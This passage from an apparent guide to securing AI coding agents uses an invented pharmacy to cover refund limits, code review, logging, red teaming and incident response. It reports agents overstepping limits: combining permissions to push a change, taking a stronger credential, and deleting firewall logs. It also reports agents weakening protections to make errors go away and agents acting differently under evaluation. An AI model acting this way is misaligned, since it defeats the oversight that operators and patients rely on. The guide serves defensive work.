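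Holding each refund before paying it can reduce the loss further. If the program waits 48 hours and a person checks the list every 24, she sees each refund while she can still cancel it, and the pharmacy loses nothing on any she recognises as false. The hold has to be longer than the time between checks, and every customer waits two days. The pharmacy could pay refunds to the original card immediately and hold only those going somewhere new, but the daily limit would then be the main protection for the immediate ones.

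The simplest way to limit a theft is to keep less money in the account. The pharmacy's main refund account holds £600,000, and a thief who got past every rule could take all of it. If the pharmacy keeps £10,000 there and a person tops it up from an account the software cannot reach, the thief gets at most £10,000 between top-ups. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* similarly advises consumers to let a shopping agent use only a separate account with a small balance and live alerts. But a busy day can use up the pharmacy's smaller balance and delay genuine refunds.

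None of these limits covers what an agent promises. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars because the airline's chatbot had described a bereavement discount that did not exist, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). An agent at the pharmacy could promise 1,000 customers refunds of 50 dollars each, while the refund program pays only the first 20 customers. The pharmacy therefore has the refund program send the confirmation, and only after it has accepted the request.

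### Physical effects

When software can cause physical harm, the last control has to act before the harm occurs and keep working even when the software is wrong. A refund limit works because a small loss of money is tolerable, but even one fatal overdose is unacceptable, and no backup or rollback can help once a patient has taken too many tablets.

Engineers use safety interlocks, devices that prevent a dangerous action unless a condition is met, such as the switch that turns off a microwave oven when someone opens the door. An interlock has to be independent of the software that gives the commands. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, replaced an earlier model's hardware interlocks with software, and the machine gave six patients massive overdoses.

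Suppose the invented pharmacy has a machine that counts tablets, packs them and puts the parcels on a belt. An interlock at the end of the belt could scan each pack, read its strength and count the tablets. It would compare them with a table of maximum amounts and stop the belt if a parcel exceeded the limit. To make it independent, the pharmacy takes these precautions:

- The table is stored in the device, and a pharmacist needs a physical key to change it.
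- The device has no network connection, so neither an agent nor a stolen credential can reach it.
- It does its own calculations, without the shared number library, because a misplaced decimal point there could otherwise mislead both the dose-limit check and the interlock.
- If it loses power or cannot read a pack, the belt stops.

The device has no information about the patient, so it would catch a pack that is dangerous for anyone but not one that is dangerous only for an 80-year-old. For those orders, the pharmacy can hold the parcels until a pharmacist has compared them with the original prescriptions. The pharmacist has to finish before the postal van leaves, because after that the pharmacy can only phone the patients and hope to reach them in time.

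Stopping is usually safe, but it can be disruptive. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration halted departures across the country because controllers were receiving unreliable information. IBTimes UK reports about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, and the agency found no evidence that AI was involved. At the pharmacy, a belt that stops too often would delay medicines people need, and staff might wedge the interlock open. The pharmacy therefore has to investigate each false stop and keep enough pharmacists on duty to pack urgent orders by hand.

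## Reviewing agent-written changes to critical code

Agents at the invented pharmacy may only propose changes to high-level components, and at least two people must approve any change to the payment code or the dose-limit check. GitHub can require these approvals but can't ensure that reviewers look for the right faults. Reviewers are much more likely to find a dangerous change if they know what each component must never do.

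### What to check in each component

For login, the reviewer must confirm that every route checks who is asking and what that person may do. A route is an address at which the software accepts requests, such as the one that displays an order. *A Non-Intrusive Traffic Analysis Framework for Authorization Risk Detection and Coordinated Response* (2026) describes properly logged-in users who can access other people's records because the server never checks whether they have a right to them. At the invented pharmacy, a customer viewing order 5012 might change the number in the address to 5013 and read a stranger's prescriptions.

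Reviewers who read only the changed lines can miss a fault in a route that the change didn't touch. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, describe an application in which an agent wrote a check for an access key and applied it to a new group of routes, but not to 11 older ones. Someone reviewing that change would have seen only a correct new check. Reviewers need a list of all the routes and the check that protects each one, preferably extracted from the code by a program. A test can then confirm that every private route refuses requests without a login, requests with an expired session, and requests from one customer for another customer's record.

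For payment code, the reviewer checks that totals balance and that a repeated request charges the customer only once. Rounding errors can stop totals from balancing. For example, an agent might write a refund function that divides the £10 price of a bundle of three medicines by three and rounds up to the next penny. The refund for each medicine is then £3.34, so a customer who returns all three gets £10.02. A thief's program that bought and returned the bundle 100,000 times would gain £2,000. A test can catch this by refunding every item in thousands of made-up orders and comparing each order's total refund with the original charge.

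Repeated requests are common because a phone that gets no answer may send the same request again. The usual protection works like this:

1. The phone sends the purchase with a unique number, such as 7731.
2. The payment component records that number, in a single step that fails if the number is already there.
3. It charges the card and stores the result beside the number.
4. If number 7731 arrives again, it returns the stored result without charging the card.

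If an agent's code charges the card before recording the payment request's number, two copies of the request that arrive together can both pass the check for an existing record, and the card is charged twice. A test that sends one copy after the other would miss this, so the reviewer should ask for one that sends both at once. She should also ask what happens if the component crashes after charging the card but before storing the result. When it restarts, it has to check with the card company whether the charge went through, instead of trying again.

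The dose-limit check has to work for extreme and missing inputs. A dose might be zero, negative or absurdly large, the patient's age might be missing, or a new medicine might have no limit on file. In each case, the check should stop the order and call a pharmacist. Agents can write checks that do the opposite. Security experts examined 20 failed attempts by the model GLM-5.3 for Wu, Ge and colleagues' *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) and found that the model tended to allow a request by default if the specification was ambiguous.

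### A dose check that looks correct

Suppose the pharmacists' screen at the invented pharmacy shows doses as "3000.0 mg", and a developer asks an agent to remove the stray decimal. The order record holds doses in micrograms, and the agent proposes this:

```
def dose_is_safe(dose_micrograms, limit_mg):
    dose_mg = round(to_milligrams(dose_micrograms))
    show_on_screen(dose_mg)
    return dose_mg <= limit_mg
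```

The function `to_milligrams` comes from the critical number module and correctly divides by 1,000. The comparison is the right way round, and the screen now shows "3000 mg". The agent's tests use a common painkiller, and they all pass. A reviewer could easily approve the change, but it makes the check useless for some of the strongest medicines.

| Invented medicine | Limit | Dose ordered | Dose after rounding | Result |
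|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 3,000 mg | 3,000,000 micrograms | 3,000 mg | Accepted, correctly |
| Painkiller | 3,000 mg | 4,000,000 micrograms | 4,000 mg | Stopped, correctly |
| Heart medicine | 0.04 mg | 40 micrograms | 0 mg | Accepted, correctly |
| Heart medicine | 0.04 mg | 400 micrograms | 0 mg | Accepted, at ten times the limit |

Rounding turns every dose below 500 micrograms into zero, which is under any limit. A test with a much bigger overdose would not reveal the fault, because 4,000 micrograms of the heart medicine becomes 4 mg and the check stops it. The reviewer could find the fault by looking up the smallest limit in the dose file and working through the check for that medicine by hand.

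The repair is to store the limits in micrograms too, compare whole numbers, and round only the figure on the screen:

```
def dose_is_safe(dose_micrograms, limit_micrograms):
    return 0 < dose_micrograms <= limit_micrograms
```

This version also rejects zero and negative doses. If the dose is missing, Python raises an error, so the reviewer has to confirm that the code calling this function stops the order when this happens.

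### Independent tests and mathematical proof

The agent's tests missed the rounding fault because the agent based them on the same misunderstanding as the code. OWASP warns that passing tests provide no independent assurance if the same agent wrote the tests and the code. It recommends that people write the tests for security-critical work such as login, permissions and input validation.

An agent's tests can look thorough but miss security flaws. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the model Kimi K3 had to write a function that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks of its own, and found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. But none of its checks tried a malicious archive, and its code failed all four of the researchers' hidden security tests.

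At the invented pharmacy, a pharmacist specifies the dose tests from the official list of medicines, without looking at the code. For each medicine, the check must accept a dose at the limit, stop a dose one microgram above it, and stop an order with a missing dose. For the heart medicine, the test above the limit uses 41 micrograms, which the faulty version would accept. Even independent tests will miss a misprint in the official list, because the tests and the code will both use the wrong limit.

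Tests try only chosen values, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible value. For the dose function, the claim to prove is that if the function accepts a dose *d* with a limit *L*, both in micrograms, then 0 < *d* ≤ *L*. A program called a solver looks for a counterexample, meaning a pair of numbers that makes the claim false. For the faulty version, a dose of 41 with a limit of 40 would be a counterexample. The repaired version has none, because its only line of code checks the same condition as the claim.

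Longer code is much harder to write proofs about, because each claim has to hold for every path through it. The pharmacy might reasonably attempt proofs for the 600 lines of its critical number module, but not for the whole order database.

An agent can help write a proof because an ordinary program then checks every step. The reviewer doesn't have to trust the agent's reasoning, but she must read the claim being proved. If an agent can't prove that the function is safe for all doses, it might add the condition "for doses of at least 1 milligram". That claim would be much weaker, and the faulty version would come closer to meeting it. The pharmacy should therefore protect the claims as strictly as the dose tests. Even a correct proof can't reveal that someone typed a limit as 400 instead of 40.

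### How often agents write insecure code

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that agents often write code that works but is insecure, and that access checks are a particular weakness. For each of 150 real vulnerabilities, Wu and colleagues removed the faulty code from its project and asked agents to write a replacement at three scales: a function, a whole file and a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether an attack on the original flaw still succeeded.

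Six agents each tried all 450 tasks once. Their code worked in 74% to 91% of tasks, but it was both working and secure in only 16% to 25%. The best result, 25.1%, came from Claude Fable 5. The averages across all six agents show how much the kind of weakness matters:

| Kind of weakness | Code that works | Code that works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety, such as reading past the end of a list | 77.5% | 34.3% |
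| Injection, such as running a command hidden in a customer's input | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Access control | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Information exposure, such as returning data a user should not see | 88.2% | 0.7% |

About 80% of the access-control code that worked still had the flaw. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that careful programmers check the length of a list without being told to, but nobody can tell from the code alone who is allowed to cancel an order, and the instructions didn't mention that policy.

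Wu and colleagues reran four of the agents with a sentence asking for secure code. For three of them, the share of code that was both working and secure rose by 15 to 21 percentage points, reaching 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The fourth barely improved, and information exposure was still among the weakest categories. A general reminder is therefore worth including, but most of the problem remains. The pharmacy may do better by stating the specific rule in each task, such as "only the customer who placed an order, or a pharmacist, may view it", although the researchers did not test this.

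Every task was built around a known vulnerability, and for most projects the researchers favoured difficult ones, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. No human programmers attempted the same tasks for comparison. Some of the researchers work for the maker of Qwen, one of the tested models. Qwen also helped write the tests and instructions, but it ranked in the middle of the models tested. The best result on *SecureVibeBench* (2025), an older benchmark of 105 memory-safety tasks, was similar at 23.8%, but the tasks differ too much for the two figures to show a trend.

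Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications in which agents had written at least 90% of the code, then randomly sampled 200 websites and other web applications that the public could reach. AI tools reported 11,150 possible flaws. The team removed duplicates and false alarms, had two researchers check each remaining case, and confirmed 1,186 flaws in 182 of the 200 applications. Broken access control was the most common kind, with 339 flaws across 64% of the applications.

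Reviewers can easily look for some of the causes. In one application, the agent had left a note to add the password check later, and the live site let people log in without a password. Unfinished work like this caused 50 flaws, 90% of them serious, so a reviewer can search every change to a critical component for notes about unfinished work. Another 100 flaws came from agents that fixed an error by weakening a protection. For example, one agent got around a login problem by adding a second login route with a fixed password in the code. A reviewer can also ask whether each bug fix removed or relaxed a check.

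Many of these applications probably never had a professional reviewer, since half were built in little more than a week. The study therefore shows what agents produce when left largely alone, not what the pharmacy's two reviewers would approve. It also has no matching group of human-written applications. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares human and AI code by running a security scanner over both in three languages. The gap was widest in Java. The scanner flagged leftover debugging code 17,533 times in one model's output and 1,948 times in the human code. A scanner matches patterns, so a flag does not prove that the code has an exploitable flaw, and scanners are poorly suited to finding missing access rules.

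### Reviewer workload

Finding such flaws takes time, and reviewers have less of it as agents write more. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026), a study of an unnamed, medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

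The company roughly reached its goal in the tenth month. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, relative to colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5, but the exact factor is uncertain because developers chose when to start.

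The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed more changes in total, but the company handled the increase mainly by moving review to AI tools.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
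| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests that merged | 91% | 85% |

He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers opened more bug fixes soon after an AI-written pull request than after others, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same margin. This suggests they were busier in general, rather than spending more of their time on repairs.

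These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that less human review is safe. A merge rate shows how many changes pass review, and the company had changed what passing review involved. Developers usually revert a change only after somebody notices a fault, and a missing access check can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. The company may also have used AI for its safer changes. He et al. acknowledge these problems and say they cannot rule out harm to quality. Their overall rates also combine all kinds of code, so they could hide a decline in the quality of login or payment code.

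This could easily happen at the invented pharmacy. Suppose 30 of its 200 weekly changes touch high-level components, and weaker review lets through one extra harmful change in every 500 of those, or about three a year. Even if the pharmacy found and reverted all three, the revert rate for its 10,400 yearly changes would rise by only 0.03 percentage points.

Other studies find that people pay less attention to AI-written changes, but the pattern varies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with a trace. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person and an AI together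 in open-source projects closed without explicit review.

Review speed also varies. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's, possibly because they were smaller and more focused. A fast merge is therefore weak evidence of either good code or careless review.

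The pharmacy can keep careful review manageable by using its protection levels to decide which changes need it. Suppose two people each need 45 minutes to review a change properly. Reviewing all 200 changes would take 300 hours a week, but reviewing only the 30 that touch high-level components would take 45. If each reviewer spends at most ten hours a week on review, to stay alert, the pharmacy needs five trained reviewers. If the number of critical changes doubled, it would need nine.

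If it can't find nine, the pharmacy should limit how many critical pull requests its agents may have open at once. The work then waits in the agents' queue, where nobody is under pressure to approve it. This slows the agents, but without a limit the pharmacy risks repeating what happened at He and colleagues' company, where about half of all pull requests got a human approval without any comments.

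### When an automated reviewer may replace a person

Anthropic has automated much of its code review. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, describes the process in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. The company sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Some entire codebases require strict human approval. Agents may approve and merge changes to the rest of the code.

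According to Clinton, a change goes through these checks:

1. Several AI agents review each pull request. Each has a narrow focus and access to records of past incidents.
2. An agent that reports a bug has to write a proof that the bug is real. Conventional scanners also post their findings.
3. The system logs every approval with the reasons for it, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes.
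4. Separate tests check rules that must always hold, such as that one user can never read another's data, and can trigger further human review.

A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", in which a person must approve its comments until it has proved reliable. The security team also tries to get malicious changes past it. Clinton reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. These figures, which come from the company that makes the product, show that the reviewers find real bugs, but Clinton doesn't report how many bad changes they approve.

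He also describes a near miss. An agent that investigates faults had no permission to change code, so it messaged an agent that did and asked it to push the fix. A human reviewer stopped the change, which the two agents would otherwise have made by combining their separate permissions.

The main objection to this kind of process is that similar models may share blind spots. Clinton says Anthropic's narrowly focused agents do not, but offers no data. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which several models, asked to choose among solutions, converged on the same plausible wrong answer. It also cites a study of test writing in which the models' errors clustered tightly while people's varied widely. If the model that wrote the faulty dose check treats rounding as harmless, a copy reviewing the code may do the same.

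A reviewing model from a different company may still miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For 56% of the tasks in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, none of the six agents produced secure code. The benchmark tested writing code, and a model may spot a flaw in review that it would have written itself. Still, the result gives little reason to assume that a second model will catch what the first one misses.

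A second reviewer can still help because blind spots overlap only partly. Wu and colleagues found that for 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six agents produced secure code, while the best single agent did so for 25%. Song tested review directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, documentation and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's top model found 56.7%.

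Song's mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than two different ones. The study is also one person's unreviewed work, and he could not verify some of his own records. The best reason for caution is that the mixed pair still missed 65 of the 150 errors.

Human reviewers also get tired and share blind spots. Two people might miss the rounding fault, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from an automated reviewer. But people may know things that are not in the code or the instructions, such as which medicines are dangerous in tiny amounts. They are also not vulnerable in the same way to prompt injection, which OWASP warns can reach an AI reviewer through the text of a pull request.

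*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that automated reviewers also sometimes reject correct code, and that more detailed instructions can make this worse. If an agent changes the dose check to satisfy a mistaken reviewer, it may introduce a fault. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) therefore judges a reviewer by whether the final program is more correct than the first draft, and counts the faults the review added as well as those it removed.

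This evidence supports adding automated reviewers almost everywhere, but using them to replace people only where a missed fault would do limited harm. At the invented pharmacy, an AI reviewer comments on every pull request. For ordinary components, it can block a release and ask for a human reviewer. For high-level components, its comments help the two human reviewers, but it can't replace either of them.

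The pharmacy could reconsider if an automated reviewer performed well enough in a trial with planted faults, but the trial would need many of them. If the reviewer caught all 30 faults in a trial, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% would take about 300 faults without a miss, and the result would apply only to similar faults and the same version of the model.

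### Independence and tool qualification in standards

Two standards that the pharmacy used to rank its components also have rules about who may review them. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires companies to review their own custom software for security weaknesses before release. If people do the review, they must be someone other than the author and know code review and secure programming, and management must approve the changes before release. The standard also allows automated review instead, so a company could comply without the pharmacy's two human reviewers.

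When an agent writes the code, a company could claim that the developer who requested the change is not the author and is therefore allowed to review it. To keep duties separate, the pharmacy treats both the agent and the developer as authors.

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, lists objectives that a developer has to meet. For some of them, someone other than the developer of an item has to verify it. The standard requires more of this independent verification as the possible harm increases, from level D for minor effects to level A for catastrophic ones.

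| DO-178C level | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 |

For example, at levels A and B, someone other than the programmer must check that the code meets its detailed requirements. At level C, the check is still required, but the programmer may do it. Where the standard requires independence for tests of those requirements, the person who wrote the code cannot also write the tests. The pharmacy's rule that a pharmacist specifies the dose tests follows the same principle.

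DO-178C also allows a tool to do the work of an independent person, but the developer may first have to qualify the tool by showing that it is reliable enough for that use. The tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output as the standard otherwise requires. A coding agent therefore needs no qualification if people verify all of its code as they would a programmer's. If they skipped that verification for level A software, the agent would need the strictest of five qualification levels.

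An automated reviewer that only comments on code falls under a milder requirement, because it can miss a fault but cannot add one. Its developer would still have to specify exactly what it should detect and show that it does so in the setting where it will work. That would be difficult for a language model, which can give different answers to the same question and which its provider may update. A program that checks mathematical proofs is a much better candidate, because it always gives the same answer for the same proof and its task is narrow enough to define exactly.

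## Testing the protections and keeping them current

The invented pharmacy now has limits in its repository, in the containers where its agents run and on its live systems. Any of these limits could be broken without anyone noticing until an agent tries something forbidden. For example, a ruleset might still be disabled, or a firewall might have a forgotten exception. The team should therefore test each limit by trying the forbidden actions before an agent does.

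### Attempting every forbidden action

The pharmacy tests its limits in a copy of the system, using agent accounts with the same permissions as the real ones:

1. The tester turns each limit in the pharmacy's table of agent rights into an action that an agent must not be able to take.
2. She uses the agent's credential for something it should allow, such as editing a product page. If this fails, the credential may be broken, and later refusals would prove nothing.
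3. She attempts the forbidden action with the same credential, using a short script. Asking the agent to do it would be a weaker test, because the model might decline before the control had anything to block.
4. She checks that the system refused the action, that the log names the agent and that an alert reached the person on duty.
5. She repeats the attempt by every other route, such as GitHub's website, a push from the command line and a request to GitHub's API.

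Each attempt has to be harmless if it succeeds.

| Forbidden action at the invented pharmacy | Harmless version for the test | What should refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the code-owner file | Add a comment line and push it on a new branch | Push ruleset |
| Edit the agents' instructions | Add a blank line to `AGENTS.md` | Read-only mount, stand-in repository and push ruleset |
| Merge a payment change without approval | Reword a comment in the payment code | Branch ruleset |
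| Count an agent's approval of critical code | Approve that same pull request from a second agent's account | Rule requiring named teams |
| Send data to an unknown address | Send the word "test" | Container's firewall |
| Read the live order database | Ask for the number of rows in an empty table | Database login |
| Delete a storage volume | Delete an empty volume made for the test | Limits on the credential |
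| Pay a refund above 50 dollars | Request 51 dollars for an invented customer | Refund program |

The `AGENTS.md` row needs three separate tests, because an edit stopped by the read-only mount never reaches the two controls behind it. The tester tries the edit inside the container, then sends it to the stand-in repository from outside the container, and then pushes it straight to GitHub under the agent's identity.

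Staging can also differ from the live system. The two have separate accounts, so an attempt blocked in staging might still succeed on the live system if the account there is set up incorrectly. The team should compare the two sets of settings, then repeat a few of the safest attempts on the live system while an engineer watches.

People and AI models can also search for routes that nobody listed, which security engineers call red teaming. NIST and two other US agencies recommend this in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test very capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies would allow an AI system to red-team only where it could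 not harm critical systems if it exceeded its limits. The pharmacy should run such a test only in staging.

### How many tests a control needs

A push ruleset treats identical requests the same way, so testing each rule once per route is informative. If GitHub rejects an edit to the code-owner file today, it will reject the same edit tomorrow unless someone changes the settings. Eight forbidden actions with about three routes each make about 24 tests, which a program can run every night.

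A check that relies on a model's judgement, such as Claude Code's auto mode, may block a dangerous command once and allow it the next time. It needs repeated trials, and even a perfect score leaves some doubt. Suppose the check fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, explains that the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance equal to 5%:

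(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If no failures occur in 60 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, *p*, is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. If the true rate were higher than that, 60 trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. For 300 trials the bound is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a good approximation.

A single failure in 60 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 8%. The team can't discard that run and keep retesting until it gets a clean one, because a check that fails 2% of the time has a 30% chance of passing all 60 trials in one run and a 65% chance of doing so at least once in three runs.

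The formula also requires trials that are independent and have the same probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes. If the tester submits one dangerous command 60 times, she learns how reliably the check blocks that command. To learn about dangerous commands in general, she has to draw 60 different ones at random from a wide collection.

Neither bound covers cases unlike those in the collection. Suppose the invented pharmacy tests its agent with 300 false instructions hidden in English-language complaints, and the agent ignores all of them. An attacker could write in Polish, put the instruction in a photograph or split it between two complaints. The failure rate for those attacks could be 50%, and the 300 trials would not show it. An attacker also looks for the case most likely to succeed instead of picking one at random.

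*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from four other countries, warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Trials should therefore look as much like ordinary work as possible.

Even a low failure rate may be too high. If a check misses 1% of attacks, a stranger who can try 200 times has about an 87% chance of getting at least one through. The pharmacy can accept this risk for a check on routine commands inside a container, but it needs a fixed rule for refunds and control files.

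### Logs that trace a change to people

When something goes wrong, the team needs to know which agent made the change, who started the agent, what it had read and who approved the result. The invented pharmacy gives every agent session a number and attaches it to each record.

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Agent | Its account, model version and host program |
| Person who started it | Her own account, and the time. For a scheduled task, the person who set the schedule |
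| Instructions | The task as she typed it, the version of the instruction file, and a list of the outside pages and messages the agent read |
| Action | The exact command or commit, the credential behind it and the result, including refusals |
| Approver | Her account, the exact version she approved, and the time |

The log should include refused actions because they may be the first sign that an agent is doing something it shouldn't. The list of outside material the agent read helps trace the cause if it is prompt injection, since the developer's own instructions would show nothing wrong.

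Agents must not be able to alter these records. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious employee asks an agent that installs security updates and has broad write access to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The pharmacy sends its logs to a separate account that can add records but not change or remove them.

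Full logs are hard to search because agents produce long, repetitive records. They may also contain sensitive information, such as medical details in a customer's complaint. The pharmacy therefore stores each complaint once, under the same restrictions as other patient data, and puts only a reference to it in the log.

The team can test the log by choosing a released change at random each month and asking someone who didn't work on it to find out which agent made the change, who started the agent, what instructions it was given and who approved the change. If this takes a whole afternoon, the log will be of little use in an emergency.

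### Signs that the controls are decaying

A control that passed every test in January can stop protecting anything by June because someone renamed a team or left the company. The hypothetical pharmacy reviews four measures every week.

| Measure | Target | What a rise may mean |
|---|---|---|
| High-level files without a valid owner | 0 | A new folder matches no pattern, or a team has changed its name |
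| Uses of bypass rights | Rare, each with a written reason | The normal route is too slow, so people avoid it |
| Approvals of critical changes within 60 seconds of the last edit | Close to 0 | Reviewers are approving without reading |
| Credentials unused for 90 days | 0 | Access has outlived its task, and anyone who finds the credential can use it |

The count of quick approvals should leave out repeat approvals of identical changes. A pharmacist who studied a dose change yesterday may properly approve it again in ten seconds after an unrelated merge cancelled her approval. Reviewers who know about the count can also avoid it by leaving the page open for a few minutes before they approve. The count works better as a reason to ask about workload than as a target for individuals.

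The 90-day limit is convenient but not based on research. The recall function is rarely used, so its credential would exceed the limit. The pharmacy can disable that credential, write down how to restore it, and practise restoring it once a year.

### Emergency access

Emergency access is a temporary, recorded way to bypass the normal controls during an outage. Without it, an engineer might keep a password with broad access in a drawer for nights when nobody is available to approve a repair.

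At the fictional pharmacy, the engineer on call states what has failed and which systems she needs. A duty manager, who cannot use the access himself, grants it from his own device. The access covers only those systems and expires after an hour. The whole security team receives an alert, and on the next working day two people review everything she did. If the repair takes longer, she asks again, and the log shows a second grant.

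The duty manager may not answer, or the program that issues credentials may be part of the outage, so the pharmacy keeps a sealed credential. It lets staff restart services and restore the previous release, but not delete data or change logs. Opening it sets off an alarm, and the team then replaces the credential.

An agent may suggest that emergency access is necessary, but it must never grant itself that access. An agent may treat almost any refusal as an obstacle to its task. When the PocketOS agent encountered a mismatched credential in staging, it found a stronger one, and an agent able to grant itself emergency access might well have done so. An attacker could also fake an emergency in a message that the agent reads. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and says that any access an agent passes on should expire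 after a set time and have a record of who granted it. The pharmacy goes further and has the engineer run every emergency command herself, although an agent may draft it.

### When an agent makes a harmful change

The order of the response matters because a hasty repair can destroy evidence and a slow investigation can let the harm continue. The invented pharmacy follows this order:

1. **Stop the harm.** If bad code is live, pause the component or return to the previous release. If the agent is still acting, revoke its credentials and freeze its container. Closing its window is not enough, because commands it has started may keep running.
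2. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logs, the frozen container and the damaged data before anyone repairs them.
3. **Find the extent.** Search for everything the agent did, everything anyone did with the same credential, and other agents that received the same instructions.
4. **Warn the people affected.** Begin as soon as step 3 produces the first names, and make any reports the law requires.
5. **Repair.** Restore a version or backup from before the first harmful action.
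6. **Test the controls again.** Agents stay off until the limits, logs and shutdown switch have passed.
7. **Close the gap.** Add the missing control, and a test that would have revealed its absence.

Suppose an agent's change disables the dose-limit check at 10 a.m. and a pharmacist notices at 2 p.m. At 400 orders an hour, 1,600 have gone through without the check. It normally stops one order in 2,000, so the expected number of dangerous orders is 0.8, but nobody knows which orders, if any, are dangerous. Staff have to stop the parcels, run all 1,600 orders through the old version of the check and phone any patient whose order it rejects.

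In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that investigators should check the agent's own explanation against records the agent could not reach. He co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the PocketOS case supports his advice.

Teams work faster during an incident if they have made the hard choices beforehand. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, recommends listing every account, key and role an AI system uses, and drawing up a decision tree that shows what the team can isolate without stopping the business and what would happen if it did nothing. For the pharmacy, one branch might require stopping dispatch whenever the dose-limit check is faulty, regardless of lost sales.

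Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The pharmacy therefore revokes an agent's credentials automatically after three refused attempts to touch a control file. It also stops all agents if the log stops receiving records, in line with the October practices, which call for a shutdown policy for when monitoring fails. A false alarm interrupts some work.

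The October practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection. The distinction helps a laboratory studying its model's behaviour, but it is little help in the first hour at the pharmacy, when nobody yet knows whether an attacker was involved and the first three steps are the same either way. The practices also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. A refused attempt to edit the dose limits would be a reasonable example, and someone should investigate it even though the control worked.

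### When to rate and test again

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical company that checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents gradually start relying on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool, inherits the purchasing agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. The permissions may have been sensible at installation, but the system around the agent had since changed.

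| Event | What the invented pharmacy repeats |
|---|---|
| A critical component gains a dependency | The trace, then the level of whatever it reaches |
| A component gains a function, or a safeguard elsewhere disappears | The component's harm rating |
| An agent gets a new model version | All trials of model-based checks |
| An agent gets a new tool or data source | Its rights, including forbidden combinations, and the tests of every new route |
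| GitHub or the agent's host program changes how it handles permissions | All fixed-rule tests |
| An owner or approver leaves | Code owners, reviewer teams and bypass lists |
| An incident or near-miss occurs | The rating, the rights and the test that should have caught it |
| A year passes without any of these | Everything |

A new model version makes the old trials much less useful, because they tested a different model. A ruleset still blocks the same files whichever model pushes the change. But a more capable model may find ways around the protections that its predecessor never tried, so another round of red teaming is worthwhile.

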